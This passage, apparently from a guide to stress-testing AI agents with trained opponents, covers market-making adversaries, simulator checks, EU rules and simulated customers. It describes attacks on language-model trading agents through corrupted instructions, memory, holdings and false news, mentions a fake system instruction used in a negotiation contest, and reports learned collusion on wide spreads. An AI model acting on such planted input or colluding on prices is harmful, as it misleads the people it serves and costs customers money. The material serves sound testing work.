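Training against the full adversary nearly halved the variation in wealth and reduced average wealth by about 3%. Almost all the benefit came from drift, as the formula suggests, because the market maker learns nothing about inventory from an adversary that only reduces trade. The last row weakens the case for adversarial training, because a simple penalty for holding inventory achieved nearly the same ratio without an adversary, although the developer had to choose the size of the penalty.

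### Using the adversary as a test

Both players were learning in these experiments. A test of a finished market maker would instead use victim-play, in which the market maker stays fixed and only its opponent learns. Spooner and Savani used victim-play to check whether their players had reached an equilibrium, and found that neither could improve by changing strategy.

A tester should reward the adversary for the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent earns than a reference market maker would under the same conditions. An adversary rewarded only for the agent's losses will put part of its effort into reducing trade. Using regret avoids this, because the reference market maker would also earn little when there are few orders.

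The adversary is more powerful than any real trader. It sees the market maker's inventory, which other traders normally cannot see, and it can reverse the market's trend 200 times in a game. A loss shows that some sequence of conditions within the bounds would hurt the agent, but not that anyone could cause it. To estimate what a rival could do, the tester can hide the inventory from the adversary and limit how fast it can change conditions.

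Randomly drawn markets are worth trying before training an adversary, because generating them requires no training. The evidence on how the two compare is mixed. In the table above, training in random markets hardly helped. *Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and random markets gave most of the adversary's improvement in Sharpe ratio. The ratio was 5.93 after training in the ordinary market, 14.79 after random markets and 16.54 after the full adversary. Average wealth fell from 66.8 in the ordinary market to 61.0 with random markets and 57.7 with the adversary.

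The same study let market makers stop quoting, or quote on one side only, when conditions looked bad. They rarely did so, and their results barely changed. The option still matters in a test because an exchange may require a registered market maker to keep quoting. The study cites minimum quoting times of 90% of the mandatory trading period at the London Stock Exchange and 50% of daily trading hours, averaged over a month, at Deutsche Börse. An agent that avoids losses by withdrawing for most of the day can break such a requirement, so the tester should record its quoting time along with its profit.

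### Clustered orders, price impact and the choice of bounds

The original model leaves out two important features of real markets. Real orders come in bursts rather than independently of one another, and a market maker's own trades move the price. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, September 2026) adds both.

A *Hawkes process* produces the bursts. Each trade raises the rate at which orders arrive, and the rate then falls back towards its usual level. At one of the strongest settings, a single trade raises the rate from 140 to 180, and about half of the increase is gone after three steps. *Price impact* means the price falls after the market maker buys and rises after it sells, by up to 1 per unit. If the impact is 1, a market maker that buys at 0.67 below the mid-price immediately loses money on the unit, because the mid-price drops by more than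 the discount.

Their adversary chooses six parameters once per game. Their market maker has a memory network that reads its last 40 observations in order, so it can learn to recognise a burst as it builds. They compared it with agents trained in a fixed market, in random markets, or with their own version of Spooner and Savani's method. The main measure was average wealth in the worst 10% of games.

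On this measure, the new agent beat Yang and Xu's version of the earlier method in all 19 test markets and beat random training in 18. The earlier method beat random training in only nine. Yang and Xu attribute its failures in the other ten to bursts of orders, to strong drift combined with frequent trading, and to differences in how busy the market is.

The agent trained in random markets probably owed some of its success to a short position that happened to pay off. It beat the earlier method in all five markets with falling prices, where a short position gains, and lost to it in all six with rising prices. It usually ended with a short position of about 1.5 units, compared with about 0.5 for the earlier method. Testers should run markets with both rising and falling prices and compare the agent's average inventory in each.

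The new agent's lead is also hard to interpret. The agent had both a memory network and a wider adversary, and no experiment separated their effects. In the ordinary market, it earned an average of 27.0, while Spooner and Savani's agents earned 65 or more with the same settings, so all the ranked agents were far from good market makers. In Yang and Xu's version of the earlier method, the adversary sets conditions once per game instead of at every step, which makes that adversary weaker than the original.

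An agent's performance depends heavily on where the market lies in the permitted range. Without drift, bursts or price impact, the new agent earned an average of 16.3 in the quietest market and 45.9 in the busiest. But all 19 test markets lay inside the bounds used in training, so the results give no evidence about markets outside them, and a robust score may only mean that the bounds were narrow.

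The bounds are therefore part of the result, and a test report should state them. A tester can start with the range seen in the asset's history, then widen it in stages, retraining the adversary each time and recording the point at which the agent starts to lose money. Setting separate bounds for each parameter also allows combinations of values that have never occurred together, so if the agent fails when several parameters are at their limits, the tester should check that combination against past data.

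### Opponents that trade in the same market

A market maker can also lose because a rival offers better prices. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) trained such rivals. Their simulator divides incoming orders among the market makers, giving more to those that quote closer to the mid-price.

The researchers first trained a market maker with no rivals, then froze it and trained a competitor to maximise its own profit in the same market. They also trained a hostile opponent whose only reward was the negative of the frozen agent's reward. Later they tested the competitor against a copy of itself and against a hostile opponent retrained to attack it.

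| Tested agent | Opponent | Tested agent's profit | Opponent's profit | Tested agent's share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without rivals | None | 506.5 | – | Nearly 100% |
| Trained without rivals | Competitor | 192.7 | 274.6 | 37% |
| Trained without rivals | Hostile opponent | 81.5 | 261.0 | 16% |
| Competitor | Its own copy | 218.8 | 222.8 | 50% |
| Competitor | Hostile opponent | 104.6 | 233.7 | 24% |

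The agent trained without rivals quoted about 2.5 from the mid-price, while the hostile opponent quoted about 1.5 and took 84% of the trades. Part of this weakness comes from the simulator, where a lone market maker receives practically every order however wide its quotes are, up to a maximum distance. Training without rivals therefore gave the agent no reason to offer good prices. The freight agent trained without rivals had a similar problem when customers became scarce.

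Rewarding the opponent for the agent's losses worked better here than in the earlier sale example, where the buyer refused every deal. In this market, any order the opponent does not win goes to the tested agent, so the opponent has to trade to do harm. Against the first agent, the opponent earned 261.0, about 5% less than the competitor that pursued its own profit. A real rival could therefore do nearly as much damage while giving up little profit. This would not be true of every market, so the tester should always report what the opponent earned.

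Wang and colleagues also trained an opponent that could adjust how much it weighted its own profit against the agent's losses, and it gave about 70% of the weight to its own profit. The agent trained without rivals earned 172.5 against this opponent, much closer to what it earned against the competitor than against the hostile opponent. If the hostile opponent behaves too strangely to be credible, a mixed reward like this is a reasonable second attempt.

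### When copies learn to keep prices high

Self-play can hide this weakness. Suppose two copies of a market maker share 100 orders a day, and each can quote at a distance of 2 or 1.5. If one quotes closer than the other, it wins 75 of the orders.

| First market maker quotes | Second market maker quotes | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 112.5 | 50 |
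| 2 | 1.5 | 50 | 112.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 75 | 75 |

The game has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with undercutting in place of confessing. If the copies train together for a long time and can observe each other's quotes, each may learn that a cut earns 112.5 for a day and 75 from then on. They may also miss the one-day gain, because they learn at the same time and their attempts to undercut may coincide, in which case each earns mostly 75.

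In self-play, both copies of the agent may settle on wide quotes and earn 100 a day, which makes the test record look excellent. Against a competitor that has not learned the same habit and quotes 1.5, the agent earns only 50.

*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which market-making algorithms learned to quote prices above the competitive level. Such agents raise legal and commercial questions, since customers pay for the wide spread.

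Training an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent removes the protection. The frozen agent may still follow a retaliation rule it learned earlier, but it cannot learn to retaliate, and the opponent keeps whatever it gains by undercutting. In the experiments above, the competitor earned 218.8 against its own copy but 104.6 against the hostile opponent. A tester who had run it only against its copy would have overestimated its profit in a contested market by a factor of about two.

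That comparison does not show collusion, because the copies met only in the test and had not trained together. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion in their experiments, and suggest this is because a random process sets the mid-price, so the agents cannot manipulate it. But the agents choose the spread, and colluding market makers would keep it wide. A more likely obstacle is that each agent saw only the price, the time, and its own cash and inventory. It could not see when a rival cut its prices, so it had no direct way to punish that rival. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents able to watch each other's quotes would compete.

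A tester can check for the problem by comparing the agent's average spread in self-play with its spread against an opponent trained to take its orders. A much wider spread in self-play is a warning sign but not proof, because two cautious agents might quote widely to protect themselves against inventory risk.

### Opponents with better information

An agent may also be trading for a client who wants to buy or sell more than the market can absorb at once. The agent splits the large order into small ones and spreads them over time. A faster trader can notice the regular pattern of orders, and may then buy first and sell to the agent at a higher price. The agent's *slippage* is the difference between the price when it started and the average price it got, usually expressed in hundredths of a percent.

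Jafree and colleagues trained a market maker against an agent that splits an order evenly over time. The market maker's input showed whether such an order was present and whether it was a buy or a sell, which is more than a real market maker would know. The trained market maker's reward came from its own trading, not from the other agent's losses.

| Large order | Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | During the order | Agent's slippage with no trained market maker | With the informed market maker |
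|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 39.6 | 150.4 | 7.05 | 0.24 |
| Sell | 38.2 | −5.0 | 10.36 | 2.31 |

The market maker did very well when the other agent was buying, yet both the buyer's and the seller's costs fell. The informed trader's profit did not come at the other agent's expense, at least compared with having no trained market maker.

The experiment doesn't show whether information makes an opponent more dangerous. A market maker adds orders to the book, which can make trading cheaper for everyone even if it exploits what it knows. A proper test would compare it with the same market maker without the information, in the same market. Jafree and colleagues had an uninformed version, but they had trained it for a quieter market, so they could not compare the two directly.

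The market maker may not have used the information well either. Its median inventory was 6 during buy orders, when the price tends to rise, but 4 during sell orders, when a trader who understood the signal would hold little or be short. It seems to have learned to hold stock whenever a large order was present, which was profitable only during buy orders. After further training, both medians moved to 2, and the researchers used the earlier version for their tests. Each direction had only 20 test games.

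Someone testing an agent that splits orders should train two opponents, one with information about the order and one without, and compare the slippage each causes. If the informed opponent causes more, a less regular trading schedule may help. The tester can then withhold the information and see whether the opponent learns to detect the order from the trades alone.

### Checking the simulator

All these tests depend on a simulated market, and an opponent can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes as well as the agent's. Researchers usually check a simulator against *stylised facts*, statistical patterns that recur across many assets and periods. Vyetrenko and colleagues compiled a long list of them, and the ones in the table are relevant to most trading agents.

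| Regularity | What the tester should find | Why it matters in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are hard to predict | Almost no correlation between successive price changes at lags over 20 minutes | Otherwise an opponent can profit from a trend that real markets lack |
| Extreme moves are common | More very large price changes than a normal distribution would produce | Inventory losses come mainly from large moves |
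| Volatility clusters | Squared price changes stay positively correlated for days | An agent needs to survive a run of bad periods |
| Orders cluster in time | Short gaps between orders tend to follow short gaps | Inventory can build up within seconds |
| Volume follows the clock | In most share markets, more trading near the open and the close than at midday | Liquidity is thinner at some hours |
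| Busy periods have narrow spreads | Spread falls as volume rises | A wide quote loses more customers when trading is heavy |
| Large orders move the price | Price change grows with the imbalance between buying and selling | Without this, trading large amounts looks free |

The last check comes closest to testing what replay cannot provide, a market that responds to the agent's trades. Jain and colleagues argue that any simulator meant for practical use needs this response, because strategies tuned without price impact may do badly afterwards. The simulator Jafree and colleagues used reproduces price impact fairly well. The price moved with roughly the square root of the quantity traded, as in real markets, and the impact then faded with an exponent of 0.168, close to the 0.19 another group had estimated.

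A simulator can pass many of these checks even if none of its traders has a strategy. Vyetrenko and colleagues describe studies in which "zero-intelligence" traders, who place orders at random, reproduced realistic spreads, price impact and extreme moves. The rules of the exchange can produce some regularities by themselves, but clustering in volatility and order flow may require traders with strategies. In the researchers' own comparison, adding a few simple strategic traders made the simulation more realistic, but it still differed significantly from real markets.

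Passing the checks therefore doesn't prove that simulated traders would respond to an unusual agent as real ones would. The statistics describe the market's typical behaviour, but an opponent looks for unusual situations. A tester should also rerun the checks with the trained opponent in the market, since an opponent that wins only by creating impossible price patterns has found a flaw in the simulator. Comparing the opponent's own behaviour with that of real traders is a separate task.

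A simple market model can be more useful than a realistic one for understanding a weakness. Spooner and Savani chose a simple mathematical market because it let them calculate the equilibrium and compare it with what their agents learned. But such a model treats orders as independent, which doesn't fit real data, so a weakness found there should be tested again in a more realistic simulator. Jain and colleagues also recommend testing on real data that wasn't used to build the strategy. Replay is suitable for this final check as long as the agent's orders are small.

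### Language-model traders

Some trading agents use a language model to read news and choose trades. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents by replaying prices from one October for about 100 large US companies in technology and other industries. The replayed prices could not respond to the agents' trades, but this hardly matters because each agent started with $5,000, too little to move the real prices. One agent chose its own tools and steps, and another followed a fixed procedure.

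The researchers corrupted one part of the system at a time.

| What they corrupted | Return of the agent that chose its own steps | Return of the agent with a fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Fell from 7.81% to 0.89% | Fell from 0.91% to 0.57% |
| Its stored trading history | Fell from 7.81% to 1.88% | Fell from 0.99% to −0.17% |
| The holdings reported back to it | Rose from 7.81% to 9.83% | Fell from 0.91% to −61.02% |

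False news lowered the first agent's return from 11.59% with genuine news to 5.26%. The heaviest loss came from telling the fixed-procedure agent that it still held a stock it had already sold. It kept selling and built up a huge short position while the market was rising. The same kind of error made the other agent buy one stock over and over. The stock's price rose, which raised that agent's return, but its risk rose too. A test that measured only profit would have counted the attack as an improvement.

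Yan and colleagues covered one month, left out trading fees and used hand-designed attacks. No opponent learned from the agent's responses. Most of the attacks also require access to the agent's files or software, which another trader would not have. False news is an exception, since anyone can try to spread it. A tester could train a language model to write misleading posts that make the agent trade badly, with the validity constraint that the model may publish only where real traders can.

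### What EU rules require

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 sets out how investment firms must test trading algorithms. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and has applied since January 2018. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, the firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release.

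The firm's testing method must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also be able to switch the algorithm off. It must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and check that its systems work correctly with the venue's. Before release, it sets limits on the number of assets and venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the positions the algorithm may take.

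The regulation also requires an annual review that includes stress tests, in which the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests measure only whether the systems can handle a heavy load, so a market maker that loses money on every trade could still pass.

The regulation requires trading algorithms to work in stressed markets, but it does not prescribe how a firm should simulate other traders. The requirement gives a firm a reason to test against an adversary that learns, like Spooner and Savani's, but a firm can also meet it with fixed scenarios. The rules do not aim to protect a firm from being outplayed by a competitor. Compliance is therefore no evidence that a trained opponent couldn't beat the agent, and a buyer of trading software who wants that evidence has to ask for it separately.

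## Checking whether generated opponents still resemble real counterparts

Suppose a service agent offers a refund and a customer can reply in three ways. Real customers accept 50% of the time, which costs the company nothing extra. Another 40% ask for a goodwill payment, which costs it 2. The remaining 10% threaten to complain to a regulator, and the agent gives away 6. With real customers, the company loses $0.5\times0+0.4\times2+0.1\times6=1.4$ per conversation on average. An opponent trained to do as much damage as possible will always threaten to complain, and the company will lose 6 every time.

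The 1.4 measures how the agent will usually fare, so estimating it requires opponents that behave as real customers do, in roughly the right proportions. The 6 measures how much damage permitted behaviour can do, and a single opponent is enough to find it, even if no customer resembles that opponent. Testers make a mistake when they report an opponent's success rate as the expected failure rate in use, or when they treat a good average with typical customers as evidence that nobody can break the agent.

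Resemblance still matters because an exploit is more urgent if a real party could find or copy it, as when a human expert learned to use the Go attack. But past records are a poor guide to how often people will use an exploit. If 10% of customers threaten to complain today, many more may do so once someone posts online that it works.

### Private conventions and language drift

Agents that learn together can settle on signals that nobody else understands. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Agents trained together learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention that a person would not immediately understand.

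Negotiating agents can drift away from human language when they train against each other. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole set, and both scored 0 if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a model to imitate these conversations and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The drift appeared when they updated both agents in a conversation, so they froze one, as in victim-play, and trained the other with one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

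The models' language stayed usable, and few of the people who later negotiated with them seemed to realise they were talking to a machine. But the models' negotiating style worked better against the frozen imitator than against people. In the table, "planning" means the model simulates how the conversation might continue before it sends a message. Failed negotiations count as 0.

| Model | Average score against the imitator | Average score with people | Deals with the imitator | Deals with people |
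|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

The last model scored a full point higher than any other against the imitator, but with people it scored slightly lower than plain imitation. Lewis and colleagues describe the imitator as too willing to compromise, so the learner had probably found it could demand a lot without losing the deal.

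If the imitator is the tested agent, the same figures give it similar average scores against the strongest opponent (4.2) and with people (4.7). Against the opponent, it nearly always reached a deal but averaged only 4.5 per deal. With people, it averaged 6.2 per deal but failed to reach one nearly a quarter of the time. The agent's problem is therefore weak haggling against the opponent and, to a large extent, failed talks with people. A tester who compared only the averages might miss this and conclude that the opponent was a fair substitute for a person.

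Lewis and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. On messages written by people, perplexity rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. They caution that the rise may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language. A tester who sees a similar rise should read some conversations before rejecting the opponent.

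### Payoffs and equilibria that people do not share

Generated opponents can also diverge from real counterparts in games without language, and the divergence does more harm when the players must cooperate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, an agent that expects perfect play takes the option that guarantees it 3, and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent tries for a shared reward of 8, but the person does not make the matching move and both get 1, the worst possible result.

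They tested the idea in Overcooked, the soup-making game. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. The first model served as a training partner and the second as a stand-in for a real player. Agents trained by self-play did very well with their own copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match the first imitation model's scores. The stand-in's mistakes explain only part of this, because an agent trained with it scored much higher. An agent trained with the first imitation model also outscored the self-play agents by a wide margin when playing with the stand-in. In most kitchens it outscored them with real people too, though less clearly.

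A generated partner used to test a cooperative agent may behave differently from people. A partner trained to raise the shared score learns to work around the agent's habits. The test score is then likely to be too high, since real people haven't had that practice. A partner trained to lower the score makes it too low, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how the agent will usually perform.

A generated partner may also pursue different goals from real people. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so agents trained on the game's reward only make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still fetch only tomatoes, and an agent trained only with partners who make onion soup spoils that person's soup. Training more partners on the same reward would not fix this, so the paper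 proposes adding partners with preferences that the game does not reward. Someone testing a seller agent could similarly add buyers who will pay extra for fast delivery, or who reject a profitable deal because they find the offer insulting.

Even when the payoffs are right, a game may have several equilibria, and self-play can settle on one that people do not play. For example, an agent could learn by self-play to drive on the left, which is an equilibrium but would be dangerous in France. The problem also arises in Diplomacy, a more complex game in which seven players need one another's support to advance their armies. In the "no-press" version, they cannot send messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) argues that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with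 unlimited computing power.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that stopping self-play early produced a strategy that worked better against models of human players, as did freezing the part of the agent that proposes moves. Updated proposals made the agent stronger when it used them only in the final games, but using them in training let it drift too easily from strategies compatible with human play. An early copy of an opponent may therefore be weaker but more lifelike, which is another reason to save copies during training.

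### Evidence that self-play can transfer to people

Self-play does not always cause drift. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) returned to the game with books, hats and balls and trained newer language models over several rounds of self-play, under three objectives ranging from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. The models did better with people than they had before self-play. One likely reason is that they started with a much broader command of ordinary English than a small network trained on a few thousand conversations.

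This result is evidence against the view that self-play in general-sum games produces agents that only work with copies of themselves. But it concerns scores, and an agent can score better with people while bargaining in a way that few people would. The result therefore supports using self-play to train an agent more than using it to simulate a customer.

Varied training also seems to help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with agents trained by six different methods, in two kitchens. The paper reports that agents trained by its own method, which varies both partners and kitchens, coordinated with people better than those trained by the earlier methods. However, variety is not enough for estimating usual performance, because a population can include every kind of customer without showing how common each kind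 is.

### Penalising distance from real behaviour

A tester can keep an opponent close to real counterparts by making unusual behaviour costly. This requires a *reference policy*, a model of how real counterparts behave. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a real counterpart gives reply $a$, $\sigma(a)$ the probability that the opponent gives it, and $c(a)$ what the reply costs the tested agent. The opponent then maximises harm minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the reference policy:

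$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,c(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \sigma(a)\ln\frac{\sigma(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the opponent behaves exactly like the reference policy and grows as the opponent favours replies that real counterparts rarely give. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the opponent pays for this. The solution is

$$\sigma(a)\propto q(a)\,e^{c(a)/\lambda}.$$

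To find it, the tester multiplies each real probability by a factor that grows with the harm, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the refund example with $\lambda=2$, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying the real probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 by these factors gives 0.5, 1.09 and 2.01, which rescale to 13.9%, 30.2% and 55.9%.

| Opponent | Accepts | Asks for goodwill | Threatens | Agent's expected cost | Divergence |
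|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 42.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| $\lambda=2$ | 13.9% | 30.2% | 55.9% | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 6.0 | 2.29 |

There is no single correct $\lambda$, so a tester should try several and report the harm at each. If the cost rises sharply while the divergence is still small, customers only slightly more awkward than usual could do serious damage. If it rises only at a high divergence, someone would have to pursue the tactic deliberately. The divergence is also easier to compare across tests than $\lambda$, which depends on the units of cost. Measuring in pence instead of pounds makes costs 100 times larger, so $\lambda$ must also be 100 times larger to give the same opponent.

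In a conversation, the divergence adds up across messages. If harm is counted only once, at the end, the same $\lambda$ leaves the opponent less freedom per message in a long negotiation than in a short one.

If the reference policy gives a reply zero probability, any use of that reply makes the divergence penalty infinite, so the opponent never uses it, however harmful it is. A model of last year's customers may give almost no probability to a trick that nobody had thought of, such as the fake system instruction in the MIT negotiation competition. The tester should therefore also train an opponent without the penalty, limited only by the validity constraints.

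The penalty also requires human data, although the appeal of self-play was that it needed none. AlphaStar's penalty for moving too far from human play depended on recorded games, and Lewis and colleagues added updates on human conversations, which served a similar purpose. The 2022 Diplomacy work trained agents through self-play while pushing them towards human play, and reports that they performed well in a 200-game tournament with people, including experts.

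A simple game may not need much human data. The Overcooked training partner was built from about eight games per kitchen and predicted real players poorly, yet training with it still helped. For a service agent, the easiest reference policy to obtain is a general-purpose language model told to play a customer, because it needs no new human data. However, its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, which is a weakness in this role.

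### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured this weakness by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

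The table compares the messages of the human customers with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The study identified these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. It also found that simulators tend to volunteer information. A person might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while a simulator supplies a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. An agent that is bad at asking questions can then pass the test without asking any.

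The researchers combined six comparisons, covering behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic target than 100. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 after the researchers told it how people behave.

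*Lost in Simulation* covered fewer tasks but a wider range of people. Its participants were recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and each completed four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The researchers chose the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%.

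| US participants | Success rate | Average gap from the simulated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall rate was almost exactly the simulated 50%. At individual levels of difficulty, the simulation was wrong by 11.7 points on average, but the errors cancelled out, so a tester who checked only the overall rate would think the simulation was accurate. The difference between dialects was largest among people aged 55 and over, with rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

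Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so this group probably included tasks where the agent had been unlucky. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent's success rate with people was only 39.0%. Bad luck does not explain that drop, because 60% was already below the agent's average of about 68% across all the retail tasks with the same simulator.

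The failures also had different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures might spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping it handle people who misread the task or leave things out.

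Automatic scoring adds another source of error. In the study with 451 people, the customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that raters can agree about a distorted simulation, so their agreement doesn't show that it is realistic. Similarly, StressSim's validity judgements can show that a simulated customer followed the rules, but not that real customers behave that way.

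The participants in both user studies were playing a role and had no refund or flight of their own at stake, so real customers may be more persistent, angrier or better informed about their own orders.

### Simulators trained on real conversations

The evidence is mixed on whether training models on what customers have actually said makes them better at playing customers than general-purpose models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, four models specially trained to simulate users or write like people scored 46.9 to 67.2, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model. The agent also succeeded less often with these four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex role instructions rather than to greater realism.

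Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) later built a better simulator in *MIMESIS*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, some of which included the users' own accounts of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for showing 13 patterns found in those conversations, such as hiding a requirement or gradually changing a demand. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but on 82.4% to 84.4% when each of three leading general-purpose models played the customer. With each of the purpose-built simulators they tested, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people.

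That human rate is the same 63.6% that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports for a GPT-5.2 agent. If it is the same measurement, the comparison mixes two agents, and part of the gap of about 20 points may exist because GPT-5.5 is the better agent. Phan and colleagues also found that agents trained with their simulator did better with nine unfamiliar users, averaging 29.5, versus 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5. All nine users were language models, so the result does not show a benefit for people.

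Training data from the setting being simulated can capture habits that general conversations lack. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72,296 recorded marketing calls for financial products to build simulated customers. These customers write shorter, more colloquial messages than customers from the other simulators compared, and move between nine groups of topics with probabilities estimated from the calls. However, the researchers set the 10% chance of staying in the same group themselves. Simulators built on real calls can still contain such assumptions, so a tester should ask which parts came from data. The tested agent also scored lowest on uncommon requests with these customers, but that doesn't necessarily make them realistic.

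A simulated customer can sound human without making the decisions a human would. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave 360 simulated shoppers lists of preferences and dealbreakers, then checked whether each bought a suitable product or left when none was on offer. The best model, GPT-5.6, did so in 73.1% of conversations. The salesperson's tone often swayed the simulated shoppers, which would make a charming but unhelpful sales agent look good. Telling a small model, Gemma 3, to write more like a person made its language more natural but cut its rate of correct decisions from 41.7% to 24.9%. Further training raised that rate to 65.2%, but the model still revealed about 2.7 more requirements in its first message than human shoppers do.

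Recorded conversations cause a subtler problem when the agent in the recordings differs from the one being tested. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that can recommend either of two products. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half its conversations ended in a purchase. Someone labels each conversation "bought" or "did not buy" and trains a simulator to act out the label it receives. A new agent that always recommends the good product would sell to 80% of real customers. But if the tester draws labels in the old proportions, only half of the simulated customers will buy, and the improvement won't show up in the results.

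The same thing happens with moods. If the old agent gave useless answers, many customers in its records ended up frustrated, and a simulator told to play a frustrated customer will get angry even at perfect answers. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing customers only by traits they had before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting their mood depend on what the agent does. They also suggest updating the customer's mood at each turn, using only the conversation so far, and training the simulator with information about the policy of the agent it will face.

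### Warning signs

Several checks can reveal that an opponent has drifted away from people, and most need only a modest sample of real conversations.

| Warning sign | How to check | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent reveals everything at once | Count the facts in its first message and in real customers' first messages | The agent never has to ask for information |
| Its messages are all alike | Compare the shares of short, polite and incomplete messages | The test covers only one kind of customer |
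| An odd phrase recurs in its successes | Replace the phrase with a paraphrase and run the conversation again | A private signal |
| Its messages become less predictable to a model of human text | Measure perplexity for each saved copy | Language drift |
| It gives up gains that a real party would take | Record the opponent's own payoff | A reward that real people do not share |
| It gives in to a friendly tone | Offer the same terms in friendly and in curt language | A customer who is too easy to please |

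People also differ from one another, so the tester needs to know how large a difference is normal. The tester can split the real conversations into two groups by speaker and compare the groups on the same measures. If the opponent differs from each group on a given measure about as much as the groups differ from each other, that difference is no reason for concern.

The right response to a warning sign depends on the purpose of the test. If the test estimates usual performance, the tester should exclude an opponent that always reveals its order number in its first message. If the test searches for exploits, the tester should keep any failure such an opponent causes and check whether it depends on the strange behaviour. Suppose an opponent writes "65 65 final 65" and the seller accepts 65. If the seller also accepts 65 when a colleague asks for that price in ordinary English, the weakness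 is real and doesn't depend on the odd wording. If only the odd wording works, a person is unlikely to find the exploit by accident, though someone else's program might.

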